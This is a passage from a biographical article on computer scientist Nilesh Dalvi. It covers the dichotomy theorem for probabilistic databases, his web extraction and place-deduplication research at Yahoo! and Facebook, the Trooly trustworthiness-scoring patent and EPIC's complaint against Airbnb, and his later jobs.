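The more usual way to expand the query includes the probability of "C and D", which is #P-hard to compute. This probability appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels out. A program that computed each term separately would therefore attempt a #P-hard computation unnecessarily. The 2010 algorithm avoids this by using the Möbius function from combinatorics, which gives the coefficient of each term after cancellation. It then computes only the terms whose coefficient is not zero.

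The algorithm alternates between this expansion and a form of safe projection. The projection requires a variable that occurs in every condition and always in the same column of any given table. If the algorithm reaches a query with no such variable, the original query is #P-hard. Otherwise the running time is at most proportional to *n*^*k*, where *n* is the number of different values in the database and *k* is the number of columns in the widest table.

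The proof that the remaining queries really are hard is the main contribution of Dalvi and Suciu, in *The Dichotomy of Probabilistic Inference for Unions of Conjunctive Queries* (2012). It has three steps, which the flight query can illustrate:

1. Consider only databases in which the airports form four levels and every flight goes from one level to the next. A journey of two flights then covers either levels 1 to 3 or levels 2 to 4.
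2. Shrink the first and last levels to one airport each. The flights from the first airport now work like the list of approved suppliers, the flights in the middle like the shipments, and the flights to the last airport like the parts in demand. The query has become "C or D", so a fast method for the flight query would also solve "C or D".
3. Show that "C or D" is hard. Suppose that a program could compute its probability quickly. Running it many times on the same tuples with different probabilities gives a set of linear equations, and their solution gives the count that Provan and Ball had proved to be #P-complete.

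The main difficulty is proving that these equations have only one solution. Dalvi and Suciu showed that they do if a certain polynomial representing the query can't be factorised. The polynomial can't be factorised for "C or D" or for any other query that can remain after the second step.

Because the third step varies the probabilities, the 2012 article left open whether most of the hard queries would stay hard if every tuple had probability 1/2. Grohe, Lindner and Standke (2023) report in *Probabilistic Query Evaluation with Bag Semantics* that later researchers proved the theorem holds even under severe restrictions on the probabilities.

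### The doctorate, the awards and later research

As a doctoral candidate, Dalvi gave a talk on the complexity of queries on probabilistic databases, which was probably also the subject of the 2007 dissertation. The dissertation received an honourable mention for the 2008 SIGMOD Jim Gray Doctoral Dissertation Award. SIGMOD Record lists Ariel Fuxman of the University of Toronto as the winner and Cong Yu of the University of Michigan as the other honourable mention. Two of Suciu's other students won the award, Gerome Miklau in 2006 and Chris Ré in 2010, according to UW CSE's *UW's Chris Re wins 2010 ACM SIGMOD Jim Gray Doctoral Dissertation Award* (2010).

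In 2014 Dalvi and Suciu won the ten-year best paper award from VLDB, a major database conference, for their 2004 paper. According to UW CSE, the award goes to the paper from the conference ten years earlier that has had the greatest impact.

Researchers still use the boundary between easy and hard queries. Grohe and his co-authors studied the number of matches, not just whether a match exists. The expected number is easy to compute, even for unions. In the example with S and T, it is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, because expected values add whether or not the matches are independent. The probability of at most a given number of matches is harder to compute, and they proved a new dichotomy for it, covering conjunctive queries that use each table once.

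*A Unifying Algorithm for Hierarchical Queries* (2025) gives a single method for several problems involving the queries that Dalvi and Suciu classed as easy in 2004. Using the rules for combining independent probabilities, the method computes a query's probability in time proportional to the size of the database.

*Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026) applies the theorem to measuring how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer, a problem that doesn't involve uncertain data. The measure is a variant of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players. For queries without "not", the largest class with a known fast method was the unions that are easy on probabilistic databases. The paper extends this result to queries with "not", such as whether some approved supplier is not in Seattle, provided they pass a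 corresponding safety test.

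## Yahoo!, Facebook, Trooly and after, 2007 to 2026

After the doctorate, Dalvi worked at Yahoo! Research, then moved to Facebook at some point between early 2011 and late 2013. A paper from January 2011 still lists a Yahoo! address for Dalvi. One from April 2014 lists Facebook as Dalvi's employer but gives a private email address, while the copy on Facebook's research site has a Facebook address. Dalvi probably left Facebook between the two versions, which fits the date UW CSE gives for the founding of Trooly, December 2013.

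Much of the research from these years is about web extraction (turning web pages written for people into structured records) and entity matching (deciding which records refer to the same real person, place or thing). Errors in both had been among the reasons for studying probabilistic databases.

### Yahoo! and the web of concepts

In *A Web of Concepts* (PODS 2009), Dalvi, Kumar and colleagues described what they wanted extraction and matching to achieve. Search engines mostly returned pages, but someone looking for a restaurant wants its address, menu and reviews, which may be on three different sites. The researchers proposed extracting such facts from many pages and combining them into one record for each restaurant, so that people could search for things by their attributes.

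The usual tool for extraction was a wrapper, a rule that picks out one kind of information from the pages of one website. Wrappers work because many sites build their pages by filling a single template from a database. Dalvi, Kumar and Soliman (2011), in *Automatic Wrappers for Large Scale Web Extraction*, give the example of a furniture company's page of local dealers. Every dealer's name is underlined in a table cell, so the rule "take the underlined text in each cell" finds all of them. A program can learn this rule from two or three names that a person has labelled.

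But someone has to label examples on every new site, which is impractical for thousands of them. A program could instead label any text that matches a list of known businesses, but some of these labels will be wrong, and a single wrong one can ruin the rule. If the program also labels text in the cell that is not underlined, the simplest rule that covers every label is "take all the text in each cell", and the list of dealers then includes addresses and phone numbers.

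Dalvi and colleagues solved this by generating the rules that different subsets of the labels would produce, then picking the most probable one. They illustrate the method with a table of five businesses, with columns for name, address, zip code and phone number. The program has labelled five cells as names, but only three are names; one is an address and one is a zip code. A simple learner turns a single label into a rule for that cell alone, labels from one row or column into a rule for the whole row or column, and anything else into a rule for the whole table. The five labels have 32 subsets but produce only eight different rules: the five single cells, the name column, one row and the whole table.

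With more labels, there are too many subsets to try. Dalvi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of learners, one of their algorithms finds every rule by running the learner exactly once per rule. It took less than a second on most of the websites they tested.

To rank the rules, they multiply two probabilities:

score = *P*(these labels, if the rule is right) × *P*(a list like the one the rule extracts)

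Suppose, using invented rates, that the program labels 30% of real names and 2% of all other text. If only the name column contains names, the program labelled three of the five names and wrongly labelled two of the 15 other cells. The probability of this is 0.3³ × 0.7² × 0.02² × 0.98¹³, or about 4 in a million. If every cell is a name, it labelled five and missed 15, and the probability is 0.3⁵ × 0.7¹⁵, or about 12 in a million. The labels alone therefore favour the wrong rule by almost three to one.

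The second probability can correct this. If every cell were a name, each business listing would have only one field, whereas real listings usually have several. Choosing only the name column gives four fields per listing, so it scores higher if lists with four fields are more than about three times as common as lists with one. Dalvi and colleagues also check how similar the listings' structures are, since a template should make them nearly identical.

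They tested the method on the dealer pages of 330 businesses, using labels from a Yahoo! database of about 600,000 business names. The labels had a precision (the share that were correct) of 0.95 but a recall (the share of dealer names labeled) of only 0.24. Learning directly from these labels extracted every name but also a lot of other text. With rules written in XPath, a language for locating parts of a page, the method had nearly perfect precision and recall. With simpler rules that extract whatever lies between two fixed strings, it was about 90% accurate, partly because some sites had no perfect rule of that kind.

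The method also worked with much worse labels. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated labels with a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.25, the F1 score for the extracted names (a combination of their precision and recall) was still 0.93. It fell to 0.41 when the labels had a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.05.

The gain was largest when the program had to extract both names and zip codes and pair them up. The new method got nearly all of the records right, while learning directly from the noisy labels found almost none, because a bad rule for either field prevented the program from assembling them.

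Dalvi and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they call the learning "completely unsupervised". Nobody has to label examples on each new site, but the team used half of the websites in each collection to estimate the error rates of the labels and the typical shape of a list. A new subject, such as hotels, would need new estimates. Yahoo! used the system for live search applications, so these tests are not the only evidence that it was useful.

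### Duplicate places at Facebook

Facebook's problem was entity matching. Users could "check in" to a place on their phones and create the place if a search didn't find it. Dalvi, Olteanu and colleagues (2014) explain in *Deduplicating a Places Database* that this produced many duplicates, often with only a name and a rough location. More than 400,000 people had checked in to Stanford University, and some of its duplicates were several miles from the campus.

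Comparing the spelling of names isn't enough to tell whether two listings are for the same place. "Fresca" and "Fresca's Peruvian Restaurant" are the same place, while "Newpark Mall Gap Outlet" and "Newpark Mall Sears Outlet" are different shops. Giving more weight to rare words, a standard remedy, doesn't solve the problem, because "Peruvian" is almost as rare as "Fresca".

The method of Dalvi and colleagues divides each name into a core, which identifies the place, and a background, which describes it. The method needs no labeled words. It assumes that each name has exactly one core word, and alternates between estimating which word that is in each name and using these estimates to work out how often each word is a core or background word overall.

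Given the three names "Starbucks Coffee", "Peets Coffee" and "Starbucks", the program first gives both words of each two-word name a 50% chance of being the core. "Starbucks" also appears alone, where it must be the core, so in the second round its chance in "Starbucks Coffee" rises to 75%. That makes "coffee" look more like a background word, so in the third round the chance that "Peets" is the core of "Peets Coffee" rises from 50% to 62.5%. Eventually the program treats it as certain that "Starbucks" and "Peets" are core words and "coffee" is background.

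Whether a word is core or background also depends on location. "Newpark" is rare in the whole database, so the program would treat it as a core word, even though half the shops in the mall may have it in their names. Dalvi and colleagues therefore divided the map into tiles and estimated the background words separately for each tile, mixing in a little of the overall estimate. On Facebook's data, the program then identified the core correctly in about 91% of names, up from 80%.

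Two names match if they have the same core. Every word that appears in only one of them must be background, and every shared word must be core in both or background in both. Suppose that "Gap" and "Sears" each have a 95% chance of being core words, and "Newpark", "Mall" and "Outlet" each have a 5% chance. The probability of a match is then

0.05 × 0.05 × (0.05² + 0.95²)³ ≈ 0.002.

A second step allows for misspellings and abbreviations. "Dish Dash Restaurant, Sunnyvale" and "DD Sunnyvale" could share the same core in several ways, and the program adds up the probabilities of these ways. Dalvi and colleagues call them "possible worlds", a term also used in research on probabilistic databases.

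The formula works less well on another of the paper's examples. Near Central Park in New York, "Central Park" and "Central Park Cafe" are different places. If "Central", "Park" and "Cafe" each have a 5% chance of being a core word there, the formula gives a 78% chance of a match, because it also counts two names with no core as having the same core. Facebook's full system also used other evidence, such as the distance between the places and who had checked in to them, which may have caught such cases.

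For the main test, people checked about 7,000 pairs of American places, of which about 2,000 were duplicates. Using names and local context, the method found 90% of the duplicates, and 90% of the pairs it marked as duplicates were correct. Comparing spelling or weighting words by rarity did clearly worse. The share of duplicates found applies only to pairs that had passed a loose filter for similar names and nearby locations, so it leaves out duplicates with entirely different names, such as "Visiting Micky" for Disneyland.

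Facebook used the method in production, and Patent Leaderboard's *Nilesh Dalvi* lists three related Facebook patents. Duplicate places were still a problem in 2019, when *Place Deduplication with Embeddings* again used Facebook's data to study them. By then, duplicates also came from the many outside sources that platforms imported.

### Trooly and its patent

Dalvi founded Trooly with Savi Baveja, a former senior partner at the consulting firm Bain & Company, and Anish Das Sarma, who had worked at Google Research and Yahoo! Research. Baveja was chief executive, Das Sarma chief technology officer and Dalvi chief science officer. Dalvi and Das Sarma had co-written a paper on entity matching in 2013, according to dblp. Press reports date the company to 2014 rather than December 2013. It may have begun in 2013 and opened for business in 2014.

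Trooly said on its website that it needed only "minimal and non-intrusive identity information" to rate how trustworthy someone was, according to Business Insider India's *Airbnb buying background-check startup founded by 3 Indians* (2017). Vanian reported that Trooly raised $10 million in 2016 and had 16 employees when Airbnb, a customer since 2015, bought it in 2017. Airbnb did not disclose the price.

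The most detailed public description of such a system is a patent that the three founders applied for in September 2014, *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person* (2015). Airbnb received a second patent with the same title and inventors, Baveja, Das Sarma and Dalvi (2019), and a third in 2021. The method has four steps:

1. A company sends in details about a person, such as name, email address, phone number and date of birth. They can also include a driver's licence number, financial account information and the identifiers of the person's devices. The system uses them to search social networks, blogs, news sites and public records, including arrest reports.
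2. It gives each document an identity score from 0 to 1 for how likely the document is to concern the right person. An unusual username that matches might score 0.9, a location within 50 miles 0.4, and a different middle name 0.1. If the score is high enough, the system adds any new details from the document to its search and starts again.
3. It looks for words and other signs of particular traits. Personality traits include conscientiousness, neuroticism, psychopathy and "badness". Behaviours include crime, sex work, civil litigation and writing "online content with negative language". Each sign has a weight, which the system multiplies by the document's identity score. It then combines the results for each trait, for example by averaging them.
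4. Fixed rules, machine learning or both turn the traits into one trustworthiness score. The system can also compare two people's traits and score how compatible they are.

Customers could weight the traits differently. A lodging service might give more weight to crime and sex work, and a ride-sharing service to drunk driving. The score could also depend on a person's friends. The method could raise or lower someone's score according to the score of a person who trusts them. This step was optional in the 2015 patent, but it is part of every version of the method in the 2019 patent's claims, which define what the patent protects.

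Much of step 1 is web extraction, and step 2 is entity matching. Dalvi had researched both for years, but the patent does not specify each inventor's contribution, so his part in designing the scores is unknown.

Because the identity score is a multiplier, a serious crime that was probably someone else's can count more against a person than a minor one they almost certainly committed. Suppose a news article reports a robbery by someone with the same name who lives 40 miles away. With the patent's example weights, the robbery counts 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 towards involvement in crime, while a petty theft that was almost certainly the person's own counts 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Baveja and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could check the documents that affect a score most, but they make this step optional.

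The patent also includes no test of whether the scores predict how people behave. This is normal, since a patent doesn't have to show that its method works well. But the public evidence therefore supports neither the accuracy of the scores nor the claim on Trooly's website, quoted by Quartz, that its predictions were less biased than traditional background checks and credit scores.

The patent covers people who try to deceive the system with false details. For example, a social media profile with no friends or fewer than three posts may count as fake and lead directly to a low score. But the patent has no equivalent of the well-informed spammer in the 2004 paper, such as someone who knows about the word lists and deletes old posts.

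### The complaint against Airbnb

In February 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, filed a complaint about Airbnb with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The complaint, summarised in EPIC's *In re Airbnb*, alleged that Airbnb was secretly rating its customers with the method in the Trooly patent. EPIC said that customers could not see, understand or challenge their ratings, and that Airbnb had not shown that the ratings were accurate or free of discrimination. It argued that this was an unfair practice and violated international AI principles that the US had endorsed.

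EPIC also argued that the scores were consumer reports, like credit reports, because they assess a person's character and reputation. If so, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require Airbnb to take reasonable steps to make them accurate and to give people copies on request. This argument seems weaker, since the passage EPIC quotes from the law covers companies that supply reports to third parties. That description fits Trooly when it sold ratings to other companies better than it fits Airbnb rating its own customers.

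Airbnb denied the central allegation. A spokesperson told Vice for the article *Airbnb Has Secret ‘Trustworthy Scores’* that Trooly had developed the patent before the acquisition and that the patent's methods "are not, nor have they ever been, employed by Airbnb".

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. EPIC relied on the patent and on Airbnb's statement that it scores every reservation for risk, but a company can own a patent without using it, and there are many other ways to score a reservation. But Airbnb had been Trooly's customer for two years before buying the company, and according to Vanian, Trooly's product searched public records and social media for signs that someone might cause trouble. In its denial, Airbnb did not explain what Trooly did for it in those years, or how closely the product resembled what the patent describes.

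In August 2022 EPIC wrote to the FTC again, about a new Airbnb system for blocking bookings that seemed likely to lead to parties. EPIC's *Supplemental Letter* describes the system as closely analogous to the Trooly method and possibly an extension of it. The resemblance is slight, at least in the factors that Airbnb disclosed. These included a guest's reviews, the length of the stay and the distance to the property, all of which Airbnb could get from its own records. EPIC also warned that such factors could disadvantage people from mostly minority areas and people with low incomes, for instance if they can travel only at weekends. Neither of EPIC's pages reports a decision by the FTC.

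The AI Incident Database's *Incident 183* collects further allegations that Airbnb banned people without explanation and discriminated against sex workers. It names Airbnb and Trooly as the developers of the system. Of its six reports, one is EPIC's own announcement and at least three others are based on one investigation by Choice, an Australian consumer group, so the six are not independent evidence. EPIC's objections and Airbnb's reply concern the companies, and neither mentions Dalvi.

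### Airbnb, Fiddler AI and Glean

The main source for Dalvi's jobs after the sale is an undated list in the biography from Glean, Dalvi's current employer. It says Dalvi led Airbnb's Trust Infrastructure group, which was responsible for scaling up real-time machine learning and core services across Airbnb's products. An unsigned profile, me.sh's *Nilesh Dalvi*, adds that the group built a platform for models that estimate risk and built tools for Airbnb's operations staff. The profile doesn't mention the patent's method. It lists Dalvi as the founder of something called Layer 9, which no other source confirms.

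Dalvi's next known post was chief technology officer of Fiddler AI, whose software monitors machine-learning models in use. It can alert a company when a model's performance changes, for example because new data no longer resemble the training data. It also helps people understand why a model made a particular prediction. Dalvi then joined Glean, which sells a search engine and AI assistants for companies' internal documents. Glean's website still listed Dalvi as a software engineer in May 2026.

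Dalvi had largely stopped publishing academic work by then. The latest entries in Dalvi's dblp list, last updated in May 2024, are two encyclopedia articles from 2018 about uncertain data. Glean's company biography mentions a "passion for advancing trustworthy AI", but Dalvi does not seem to have given a public talk or interview, or written an article, about AI risk or trustworthy AI.
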